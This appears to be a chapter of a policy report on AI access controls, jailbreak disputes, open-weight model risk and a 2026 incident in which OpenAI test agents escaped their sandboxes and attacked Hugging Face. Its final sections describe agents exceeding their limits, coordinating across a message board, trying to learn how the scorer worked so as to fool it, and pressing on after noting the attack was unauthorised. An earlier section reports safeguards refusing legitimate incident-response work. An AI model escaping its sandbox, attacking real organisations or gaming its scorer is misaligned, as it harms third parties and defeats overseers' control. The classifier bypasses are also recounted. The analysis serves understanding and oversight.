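Suppose a developer tried to screen everyone instead of asking people to apply. The model has 1,000,000 users, of whom ten are malicious. A very good screen might catch 95% of the malicious users and wrongly flag only 1% of the others. On average, it would catch 9.5 of the ten but also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so fewer than one in 1,000 flagged users would be malicious.

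This is the *base-rate problem*. When almost everyone is innocent, even a small error rate produces far more false alarms than real ones. At an hour per flag, staff would need about 10,000 hours, or five years of one person's work, to find nine or ten criminals. Closing every flagged account would be quicker but would punish about 10,000 innocent people.

Fable's classifiers have the same problem, but their mistakes do less harm. If they trigger in 5% of a million sessions, 50,000 sessions get at least one answer from the weaker model, and almost all of those users are probably honest. Most of them get slightly worse answers to some questions. A developer can accept a very high rate of false alarms when that is the consequence, but not when it is a ban or a report to the police.

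Now suppose that the public gets a version with safeguards, and 2,000 people apply for a less restricted one. All ten malicious users are among them, because they have the most to gain. The same screen catches 9.5 of the ten again but flags only about 20 honest people, so about one in three flagged applicants is malicious. Staff could review the flags in less than a week.

The screen is no better at catching criminals than before. If it misses each of them independently, there is still about a 40% chance that at least one gets through, and that person now has a more dangerous version of the model. But staff have more time for each applicant, and if closer checks raised the catch rate to 99.5%, the chance of missing anyone would fall to about 5%.

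A short list also excludes people who are never screened. The other 998,000 include students, small charities with no security staff, and programmers who won't know they need access until an attack begins. Some can't apply because they are under 18 or live where OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak. Others are refused without explanation. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a self-described security researcher reported that OpenAI refused them even though they had passed the identity check, while Anthropic had approved them at once. A single complaint can't show how common such refusals are.

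### The investigators whom the safeguards blocked

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, ran into the problem in July 2026 while investigating an intrusion by AI agents that OpenAI was testing. Its staff needed to analyse many logs quickly, and first tried leading models that run on their developers' computers. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the analysis meant submitting real attack commands and exploit code, and the developers' safeguards blocked the requests. The company complained that the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Fortune (2026) later reported that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and that they had refused a large part of the work.

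The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. With AI doing the analysis, they finished in hours what would usually take days. So safeguards meant to stop attackers got in the way of the victim, and an American company relied on a Chinese model to investigate what an American company's agents had done. (Open-weight models also give attackers a way round vetting.)

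Anthropic's Defense Access explicitly covers responding to break-ins and analysing malware, so Hugging Face's staff could now get approval for such work in advance. But a victim that applies only after discovering an attack may have to wait two days for a decision. Trusted access therefore works better for organisations that have someone whose job is to prepare for attacks than for a small firm facing its first intrusion.

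### The order of 12 June

Three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 launched, the American government imposed a very different test for access, based on nationality. On 12 June 2026, it sent Anthropic a letter ordering the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said this included its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that an American official had confirmed it came from the Commerce Department.

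CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* makes clear that the letter did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans, because the letter took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. The government said that a trusted partner had found a *jailbreak*, a way around a model's safeguards, that gave Fable capabilities at the level of Mythos. Gold (2026) reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the partner was Amazon. If the government was right, anyone with a Fable account could have obtained capabilities that Anthropic thought only vetted organisations should have, and there was a good case for acting quickly.

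Anthropic agreed that Amazon's researchers had bypassed a safeguard but disputed that this was dangerous. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it reported that Fable, with the safeguard bypassed, had identified several software flaws and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write code demonstrating the same exploit.

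This is an argument about marginal risk. Fable's classifiers were meant to block some harmless work as a precaution, so someone can get past them without reaching anything dangerous. Anthropic distinguishes such minor bypasses from a *universal jailbreak*, which unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Before the launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none, although the British institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

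Anthropic made the right comparison, and it is the most specific evidence either side has published. But the company had an obvious interest in the result, and Gold said the risks Anthropic worked on with the government were undisclosed. So an outsider can't tell whether officials knew of something worse or had misunderstood a minor finding.

The two sides also disagreed about what to do after a bypass. Anthropic argued that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible, and that a general standard of recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases. It said governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law. The White House treated the order as temporary. Its AI adviser, David Sacks, wrote that he hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and that Fable would return as soon as possible, according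 to InfoQ (2026).

Unexpectedly, the model with fewer safeguards returned first. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore that model, Mythos 5, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fortune (2026) reported that the department's letter didn't change the restrictions on Fable. This sequence makes sense if officials trusted a list of known users more than they trusted the classifiers.

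On 30 June the department withdrew the controls on both models, and access to Fable resumed the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so the fix inconvenienced honest users, although Anthropic said the bypass had given attackers nothing new. The company promised the government earlier access for testing and faster warnings about serious jailbreaks.

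Anthropic and its partners have also begun drafting a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. It would rate each jailbreak on how far it takes someone beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score very low on the first criterion. With an agreed scale and independent testers, the two sides could have debated the finding's score before anyone withdrew a model.

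### Does nationality measure trustworthiness?

Nationality is a poor guide to what someone will do with a model. Suppose 600,000 of a model's million users are foreign, and so are nine of its ten malicious users. Banning all foreigners would prevent 90% of the misuse and 60% of the legitimate use, and the one malicious American would keep access. In Anderljung and Hazell's terms, the ban's targetedness ratio is 1.5. Even if every malicious user were foreign, the ratio could not exceed 1.7, because the ban would still block 60% of legitimate use. The filter in the earlier invented example had a ratio of 90.

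The order also applied to people helping to make the models safer. Some of Anthropic's foreign staff may have worked on the safeguards, and the British institute's testers had come closer than others to a universal jailbreak. Anyone at the institute without American citizenship would have lost access.

The argument for the rule is stronger if its purpose is to keep a capability from rival states. An honest engineer may live under a government that can force her to hand over access, and American courts may be unable to protect or punish her. Export law can already treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a *deemed export*. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick using the term when he withdrew the controls.

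But a ban on all foreigners is much too broad for that purpose. It treats a British hospital like a Chinese intelligence agency, and it doesn't stop a foreign agency from using an American's account. Anthropic assesses the risk more directly in the October version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, which takes into account an applicant's legal environment, the chance that someone could compel the applicant to share access, and whether the applicant mainly serves military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. These factors may still lead to unfair refusals, but they at least concern how a capability might end up in the wrong hands.

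Checking nationality would also affect users who have nothing to do with security. A company with a public chatbot would have to ask millions of people for a passport, including those who only want help with a spreadsheet. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises companies to consider whether they need controls for determining AI users' nationality.

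### When the user is the state

Identity checks don't help when the dispute is over what a known customer may do with a model. Anthropic and the Pentagon had such a dispute in February 2026 over military use of Claude. Anthropic wanted to exclude mass surveillance of Americans within the United States and fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that a supplier's rules should not limit his department and that any lawful use should be allowed, as Bellan (2026) reported in *Anthropic vs. the Pentagon*.

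There is a serious argument for the Pentagon's position. Voters can remove a government, Congress can change the law and courts can enforce it, whereas nobody elected Anthropic's executives. If each supplier could add its own limits, a company's private views would restrict what the armed forces may do, and companies might impose conflicting rules. Anthropic accepted much of this. It wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and added in a follow-up statement that its exceptions concerned broad areas of use, not particular operations.

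Anthropic gave a different reason for each exception. It did not think current models were reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and warned that using them could endanger American soldiers and civilians, as quoted by Built In. This concern is about accidents, and testing could in principle show whether a model is reliable enough. Anthropic objected to mass domestic surveillance on the grounds that it violates fundamental rights. That objection applies even to a system that works perfectly, and better reliability would make the problem worse.

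People who trust the law to limit surveillance have less reason to want Anthropic's exception. If the law already forbids the worst kinds, the Pentagon gives up little by accepting the exception, and "any lawful use" protects citizens nearly as well. But if AI can assemble a detailed picture of someone's life from data that the government may lawfully collect, the exception matters a great deal, because it lets a supplier prevent a harm that the law does not yet forbid. The public, however, has no say in which harms the supplier chooses to prevent.

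The two sides did not compromise. According to TechInformed, Anthropic said the department would contract only with companies that accepted any lawful use and removed safeguards for the two disputed cases. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said officials had also threatened to call the company a "supply chain risk", a label he said was historically reserved for America's adversaries. On 27 February Hegseth said he was ordering that designation, and Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) defended the exceptions the same day. The Hacker News' *Pentagon Designates Anthropic* (2026) reported that President Trump said he was ordering every federal agency to phase out Anthropic's technology within six months.

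The Pentagon's argument for making its own decisions justifies buying from someone else, as a customer that dislikes a supplier's terms normally can. It is a much weaker justification for the designation, because a company's refusal of two uses, under terms it states openly, does not show that its product is a security risk.

### Who chooses the trusted users

The Pentagon complained that a private company was deciding what its customers could do. Smaller organisations have a similar complaint about access to Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported in June that organisations had been lobbying Anthropic for it for two months, and that the company had not said when its formal application programme would open.

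The choice of who gets access has commercial consequences. Two of the original Glasswing partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products. A smaller competitor without access might take much longer to find the same flaws and could lose customers, even if its staff were equally trustworthy. Anthropic also decides whether an approved company can use the model in products for clients, and so far it does not accept applications for products that let clients direct the model themselves.

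Applicants have little protection against mistakes. OpenAI once removed access from some Daybreak Blue users because of a technical error in its verification process. It apologised and asked them to reapply, but did not guarantee they would regain access. Its support staff can't override a failed identity check or explain the checks behind it. Anthropic is more generous and lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, but it still judges the new application itself.

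If unrestricted access is too dangerous, though, someone has to choose who gets access. Letting the government choose would give the decisions public authority but not necessarily better reasons, as the order of 12 June shows. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of government-approved partners, according to Gold. OpenAI replied that such a process should not become the long-term default. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body bringing together companies and public agencies might eventually be the best place for work like Glasswing.

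An independent body, whether its members came from industry or government, would be an improvement if it published its criteria, gave reasons for refusals and heard appeals. It would also need the power to enforce its decisions, because developers hold the weights and could otherwise ignore them.

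## Open-weight models, 2024 to 2026: safety when nobody can screen the user

Trusted access works only while the developer keeps the weights. Once anyone can download a model, the developer has no list of users to check and no accounts to close. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, describe five ways in which an open-weight model differs from a closed one. More people can get it, they can alter it more freely, and they can run it on their own machines. The developer can't take it back and usually can't see what anyone does with it. (Narayanan and Kapoor, whose essay argued that safety is not a model property, were both among the 25 authors.)

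The same differences produce the benefits of open-weight models. A hospital can analyse patient records without sending them to an outside company. A researcher can repeat an experiment on exactly the same model years later, whereas developers of closed models regularly retire theirs.

### What is lost and what is left

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up identity checks, monitoring, the power to ban a user and the filters around its own product. If someone later finds a flaw in the safeguards, the developer can publish a better version but can't make anyone switch to it.

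Trained refusals stay in a model's weights until users remove them. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by Britain's AI Security Institute, found that safeguards barely hindered the testing. One model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a task, and the testers got past this by repeating the request a few times. People also share "abliterated" models, which are copies with the refusals already removed. Catherine Flick, a professor at the University of Staffordshire, explained in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that removing refusals doesn't make a model more capable.

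The developer can still test a model before release and decide not to publish it. Laws against harmful uses still apply, and so do downstream defences such as email filters. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could also arrange some monitoring with companies that host models for others. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*. Even at half a byte per parameter, the weights would fill 1,400 gigabytes, far more than a home computer's memory, so most people would use such a model through a hosting company. But a well-funded criminal group can rent its own servers, and many smaller models run on a laptop.

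### Marginal risk in six steps

The loss of these safeguards doesn't show that a release adds much harm, because attackers may already have other tools that work as well. Kapoor and colleagues propose a method for assessing the added harm. Analysts first name a specific threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. They describe how much of this harm already happens without open-weight models and the existing defenses against it. They then look for evidence of what open-weight models add, and ask how easily defenders could respond. Finally, they state their assumptions and uncertainties.

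The paper works through two cases.

| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Making sexual images of real people without consent |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Hackers, from individuals to states, look for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups target people they know and public figures |
| Existing risk | Attackers have long had automated tools, and need only one flaw | People already use Photoshop and face-swapping; one Telegram bot made over 100,000 images of women |
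| Existing defences | Layers of security; rewards for reporting flaws; defenders can run the same tools first | Platforms can take down known images, but the software is already widespread |
| Evidence of added risk | No known case of successful malicious use | Users can adapt a model to a specific person, after which non-experts can use it; there are real victims |
| Ease of new defences | Good, because AI also helps defenders find flaws and detect attacks | Poor for the models, some of which run on a phone; better for specially adapted versions and the images themselves |
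| Main assumptions | Defenders keep better tools and invest in using them; better models don't sharply favour attackers | Released models will stay in use; small or encrypted platforms will escape moderation |
| Verdict | Low added risk | Considerable added risk |

A closed image generator can refuse to make sexual images of real people, so publishing its weights removes a useful safeguard. Requests to find software flaws are harder for a closed model's developer to screen because defenders make them too, so publishing the weights removes less protection if the screening was already unreliable.

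Kapoor and colleagues also applied their steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. They said this made the studies insufficient to demonstrate an added risk, but didn't make them wrong. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing alternatives.

The method covers only threats that somebody has thought of. It also doesn't weigh the added risk against the benefits of a release, so a finding of considerable risk is not enough to show that a developer should keep the weights private.

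### Does the cyber verdict still hold?

The conclusion about sexual images still holds, because nobody can withdraw the image generators already in circulation. The one about software flaws depended on there being no known successful misuse and on defenders staying ahead of attackers.

In July 2026 the British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3 together. In one of ten runs, it completed the 32-step simulated network attack that was also used to test Mythos Preview (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026). On average it reached step 17, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The institutes also asked models to write exploits for 41 real flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web code. Kimi K3 never gained full control of its target, whereas the leading models averaged 20 successes. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

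The 2024 verdict was reasonable for what it covered, but it can't be extended to these models. It concerned finding flaws, and Kapoor and colleagues warned that other cyber threats, such as writing malware, needed separate analysis. An open-weight model can now sometimes exploit a series of flaws to take over a small, weakly defended network, if someone first gets it inside. The tests don't prove that the added risk is high, because the simulated network had no staff defending it and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had built in a route for the attack.

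Using these results to estimate marginal risk is also a problem, because the institutes turned off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities. A criminal with an ordinary account has to deal with those safeguards. Marginal risk therefore depends on how Kimi K3 without effective safeguards compares with a public closed model that has them, and Kimi K3's disadvantage in that comparison may be much smaller.

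To update the verdict, researchers would have to give groups of similarly skilled attackers an open-weight model, a public closed model or older tools, and compare how often each group breaks into a network defended by people. They would also need to find out which models criminals use and how quickly hospitals, small firms and large companies patch their software.

Cost also needs measuring, because a weak model can do a lot of damage if attempts are cheap and there are many possible victims. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 71 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus. If a model succeeds one time in ten and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is about 65%.

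### How far open models are behind

The assumption that defenders have better tools depends on closed models staying ahead. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into a single index, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and 7 points, so open models do not appear to be catching up on this index.

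AISI did find a narrower gap on cyber tasks, putting GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. Both did worse on long simulated attacks, where GLM-5.2 matched a model almost seven months older and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a model seven months older that had not been at the frontier. AISI considers the long attacks weaker evidence because it used fewer of them.

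AISI warns that its results don't cover other capabilities, such as biology. They also don't predict how soon an open-weight model will match the sudden jump in cyber skill that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

Other estimates of the gap vary with the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the most capable open-weight models were about seven months behind at judging the assembly of IKEA furniture from photos. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that Moonshot's model was about six months behind overall. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't train on, and finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But the private tests may exaggerate the gap if outside hosts run the open-weight models badly.

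Kimi K3 was closer to the frontier on general tests than on cyberattacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, or training on another model's answers, may explain the gap. The American government had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to train Kimi K3. Fable's classifiers block advanced requests about cyberattacks, so its answers would have contained little about them. If this is right, a safeguard on a closed model can also slow the spread of a capability to open-weight ones. But Lambert thinks distillation contributed relatively little to Kimi K3, and Moonshot may have put less effort into cybersecurity.

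### What defenders do with the delay

If an open-weight model will match today's best closed model in a few months, withholding the closed one mostly gives defenders time. Suppose a new model can find 10,000 serious flaws, and defenders repair 1,000 a month. If attackers get an equally good model after four months, 6,000 flaws remain. A seven-month delay would leave 3,000, but doubling the speed of repair would leave only 2,000 after four months. If nobody repairs anything, the delay postpones the attacks without making them less successful.

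Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, makes the general case for using this time well in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She was responding to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to track advanced chips, protect weights from theft and build stronger safeguards into models. She accepts that AI may make catastrophic attacks easier, that some people will attempt them, and that society isn't ready, but rejects the conclusion that governments must therefore indefinitely prevent dangerous models from spreading.

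Toner's main argument is that building the best model of the day gets more expensive every year, while reproducing any particular ability gets cheaper. A government can watch the frontier by concentrating on a few huge data centres. Keeping everybody from having a model that can help a novice make smallpox is much harder, because within a couple of years such a model may run on a gaming computer. Controls would become more invasive and less effective. Toner compares this to a world where a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium, until the authorities have to watch anyone with a large plot of land.

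Toner calls the time between a capability's appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an *adaptation buffer*. During that time, governments and companies know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Her examples include helping power and water companies improve their security, screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing broader vaccines, though she says she isn't an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

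She supports delaying the release of new capabilities if the delay lengthens the buffer. Better forecasts also lengthen it, because defenders can start preparing before the dangerous model exists. She adds that many people who say they want nonproliferation turn out to want a delay of a year or two, which is close to her own view.

A lag of about four months is short for this strategy. A software company may be able to fix its worst flaws in that time, but a hospital may not be able to replace old equipment, and broader vaccines will take years. Toner admits that the buffer may be too short and that new techniques could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. Still, a short lag doesn't make permanent restriction easier, because the falling costs that shorten the lag also make restriction harder. A short lag does make early forecasts more valuable and strengthens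 the case for delaying the few capabilities that need slow defences. Toner doesn't apply her argument to AI systems that escape human control, because people have much less experience of adapting to such a threat.

### When wide access helps defenders less than attackers

A common argument for open weights is that AI helps defenders more than attackers, so everyone should have it. Researchers at CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, found no single answer to whether AI will favour attack or defence in cybersecurity. O'Keefe argued in May 2024 that even if a technology favours defence, widespread access to it can still increase risk or be worse than another policy.

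A freely available AI tool can help defenders wherever they use it and still increase the total number of break-ins. Suppose that before the tool is released there are 100 successful break-ins a year, half at large firms and half at small organisations. Large firms then use the tool to repair their systems, and their break-ins fall from 50 to 10. Small organisations have nobody to run it, but attackers use it against them, and their break-ins rise from 50 to 120. The total rises from 100 to 130.

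Free access can also be the wrong policy even when it reduces harm. If it cut break-ins to 60, but giving the tool to defenders first would have cut them to 30, early access for everyone would have allowed 30 avoidable break-ins.

*The dual-use gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also discusses who benefits from better defences. Small organisations, local governments and the people who maintain open-source software may lack the tools or the expertise. Publishing weights solves only part of this problem, because a small charity can download a model and still be unable to afford security staff.

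### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and said it would publish the weights by 27 July. The day after the launch, Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who had become OpenAI's head of strategic futures, responded in a post on X, which onusoz (2026) reposted in full. Ball thought the model was about as good as the best public models from the start of the year. He said it probably made the world slightly more dangerous, though not noticeably, and that he might be comfortable with its release. He expected later open-weight models to be dangerous enough to notice.

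His more controversial claims were economic. He called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage companies from investing in better ones. If open-weight models came to dominate, he wrote, the state might end up providing AI as public infrastructure, which he called "full AI communism". He also guessed that the Trump administration would do best to issue official warnings that made American businesses wary of Chinese models, and that these warnings wouldn't need to be very well justified.

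Kristian Stout replied in *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), written for the International Center for Law and Economics, a research group that generally favours markets over regulation. He argued that a product can become cheap and widely available without the state providing it. Linux is a free operating system, yet companies kept investing in software and built Android and much of the cloud-computing industry on it. In his view, Ball couldn't claim both that frontier models are very valuable and that free models will stop people investing in them.

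The two claims are compatible, though, because a valuable product can have a short life. Suppose a model costs $2 billion to build and earns $500 million a month until a free equivalent appears. It would earn $3.5 billion with a seven-month lead but only recover its cost with a four-month lead. Stout's point about communism is stronger, since hardware and cloud companies could have commercial reasons to pay for free models.

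Lambert agrees with Ball that open-weight models reduce investment at the frontier, but he welcomes this because slower progress would give society more time to deal with new capabilities, and more organisations would have some influence over them. So if Ball is right about investment, people who fear the next frontier model may see that as a reason to support open weights.

Stout would not restrict the weights, but would make the companies that provide models responsible for detecting abuse. If Moonshot did copy Fable through fraudulent accounts, Anthropic was in the best position to notice, because it could see the accounts, payments and patterns of requests. This is a sensible answer to distillation, but it does nothing about someone who downloads Kimi K3 and attacks a hospital with it. Against such attacks, Stout relies on better defences, including cheap open-weight models that could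 check for phishing on billions of devices.

On 24 July Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies published a joint letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which had more than 270 signatories by 3 August. Google and OpenAI joined within days, but Anthropic had not signed, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). The signatories concede that developers lose control of published weights and that altered copies are hard to trace. They oppose a ban because defenders need models as capable as their attackers' models and relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

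Hugging Face's experience that month supports the point about defenders, since its investigators turned to GLM-5.2 after closed models blocked their work. The signatories' comparison with open-source software is weaker, because users of an open-source program generally want its flaws fixed, while an attacker doesn't want a model with better safeguards and can keep using the old one.

### Who gains from restriction

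Critics see a commercial motive in the closed developers' safety concerns. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that many of these concerns are sincere but that cheaper rivals threaten the companies' business. The AI governance researcher Kristy Loke found it suspicious that the companies were calling for slower development just as Chinese models were undercutting their prices. A ban on those models would protect American developers from competition whether or not it improved safety.

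The companies on the other side also have a financial motive, since many of the letter's signatories sell chips or rent out computers, and a free model gives customers a reason to buy or rent more. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, used his first post on X to oppose a ban, according to Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026).

A speaker's motive is a good reason to check a claim, but it doesn't make the claim false. Two government institutes tested whether Kimi K3's safeguards block cyberattacks, so nobody has to take Anthropic's or Nvidia's word for it. Each side could cite part of the results, because the safeguards didn't block the attacks but the model was well behind the frontier. Claims about future models or the effects of a ban are harder to check, so the speaker's interests deserve more attention there.

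Independent testing is especially important before an open-weight release, because the developer can't reverse it. Yet the White House left American open-weight models out of its voluntary testing framework in August, according to American press reports relayed by Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) ("White House AI review excludes American open-weight models"). The framework covers only closed American models with the most advanced cyber capabilities, which developers are asked to submit before release. A model behind the frontier can still be the first at its level of capability that criminals can use without safeguards. The exclusion does make some sense while open-weight models are behind closed ones, and people familiar with the plan said that open-weight models might need testing later if they improved enough.

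By November the administration was considering requiring American companies to disclose their use of Chinese models, to discourage that use without banning it, according to a Reuters report in Hindustan Times, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. This was close to what Ball had predicted. The same month the administration restricted remote access to advanced American chips, according to Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). That could slow the training of the next Chinese model, but it can't remove copies of earlier ones that people have already downloaded.

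## July to December 2026: harm that no user intended

The dispute over open weights is about people who might misuse a model. In July 2026, however, OpenAI staff were testing the company's AI agents when the agents broke into Hugging Face, although nobody had asked them to. (An *agent* is a model that works through a task on its own, using tools such as a web browser or a command line.)

### The break-in at Hugging Face

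The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can attack software. Each agent had to break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden string of text called a flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents worked in *sandboxes*, isolated virtual computers that should have kept them off the internet and apart from one another. OpenAI used fewer safeguards than in its products because it wanted to measure what the models could do.

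From 8 July, some agents used a shared internal service to leave each other messages and to reach the internet. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring did not raise an alert until 19 July, the day agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI traced the attack to its test on 20 July.

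Fortune reported at the time that the agents had been looking for the test's answers in Hugging Face's datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, came to a different conclusion after six days at OpenAI. (Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.) Many agents had already worked out the flag without using the intended flaw, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to check how they had got it. The investigators think the main motive was to learn how the scorer worked, so that the agents could fool it. OpenAI's scorer didn't check how agents got the flag, so the attack did nothing for their scores.

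The choice of tasks contributed too. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and some of those may have had no solution. The agents rarely gave up, and 93% of the tasks they discussed in their messages were among those 198.

Wijk and his co-authors took no payment from OpenAI and received more than a thousand complete transcripts. OpenAI was allowed to remove non-public information from their report, but they say the report mentions every important removal.

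### Other tests that reached real targets

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude had broken into three organisations during security tests. It found the cases by reviewing 141,000 test runs, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests were misconfigured, dated back to April and involved Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model.

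Meta later said that a misconfiguration during testing by an outside company had let its Muse model reach the internet, where it hacked another company. After questions from the Wall Street Journal, Google disclosed in September that Gemini had broken into three companies in May.

Developers run so many tests that a very rare failure can still happen several times. With 141,000 runs, a one-in-50,000 chance of a break-in on each run would produce about three break-ins.

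Britain's AI Security Institute, or UK AISI, saw a much higher rate in a single test. It set agents a security challenge on a simulated network and ran it 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. One agent tried to trick the maintainers of a real software project into accepting a harmful change. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

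Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. These counts show how much more often Mythos 5 misbehaved only if the two models had about the same number of runs.

According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the simulated networks that the agents were allowed to attack and named several systems as off limits. But the institute had connected the agents to the live internet so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It had also switched off GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber classifiers.

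### Nobody to screen and no release to block

None of these tests involved a malicious customer, so an identity check would have rightly approved everyone running them. Trusted access may even concentrate the risk of unintended harm, because vetted users get models with fewer safeguards.

Rules about release would not have helped much either. The model that drove the attack on Hugging Face was for internal research, and OpenAI never meant to publish it. Even California's vetoed SB 1047, which covered some internal use, would have let a developer run a test like this one before the bill's main risk assessment. (The bill's requirement to be able to shut a model down would have applied earlier.)

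Laws against harmful uses are usually hard to enforce against an anonymous criminal abroad. Here the people involved were easy to find, but none of them had intended a break-in. A court could still consider whether OpenAI had been careless in how it ran its test.

Downstream defences did better. Hugging Face detected the intrusion after OpenAI's agents had reached its servers, but before OpenAI knew that they were responsible. Hugging Face's defences did not depend on whether anyone had intended the attack.

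After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises shared infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model had the standing instructions and software it has in ChatGPT. OpenAI also found that its current monitoring system, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Neither measure changes the model's weights, so Narayanan and Kapoor's point that safety depends on context, which they had made mainly about misuse, also applies to accidents.

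A hundredfold reduction is less reassuring when there are many agents. If 5% of 20,000 agents (1,000) would attack other systems without the extra protection, ten would still do so with it. In July a single agent set up the message board that hundreds of others later joined.

### Dispositions or engineering?

People drew two different lessons from these incidents. One is that the models themselves have a dangerous tendency to pursue a goal beyond the limits their operators set. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, took this view in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence and called the incident "a major warning shot". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that more capable agents with the same *misalignment* could have caused catastrophic damage. Misalignment is a mismatch between how a model behaves and what the people responsible for it want. He worried that within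 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over a large share of the internet's computers. This is a guess about capabilities, not a result of the investigation.

The agents' written reasoning is the best evidence for this reading. Some noted that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised but carried on. One stopped because it had not been told to attack a real company, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO". A few refused to take part. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly joined it, partly because they were generally inclined to help other agents.

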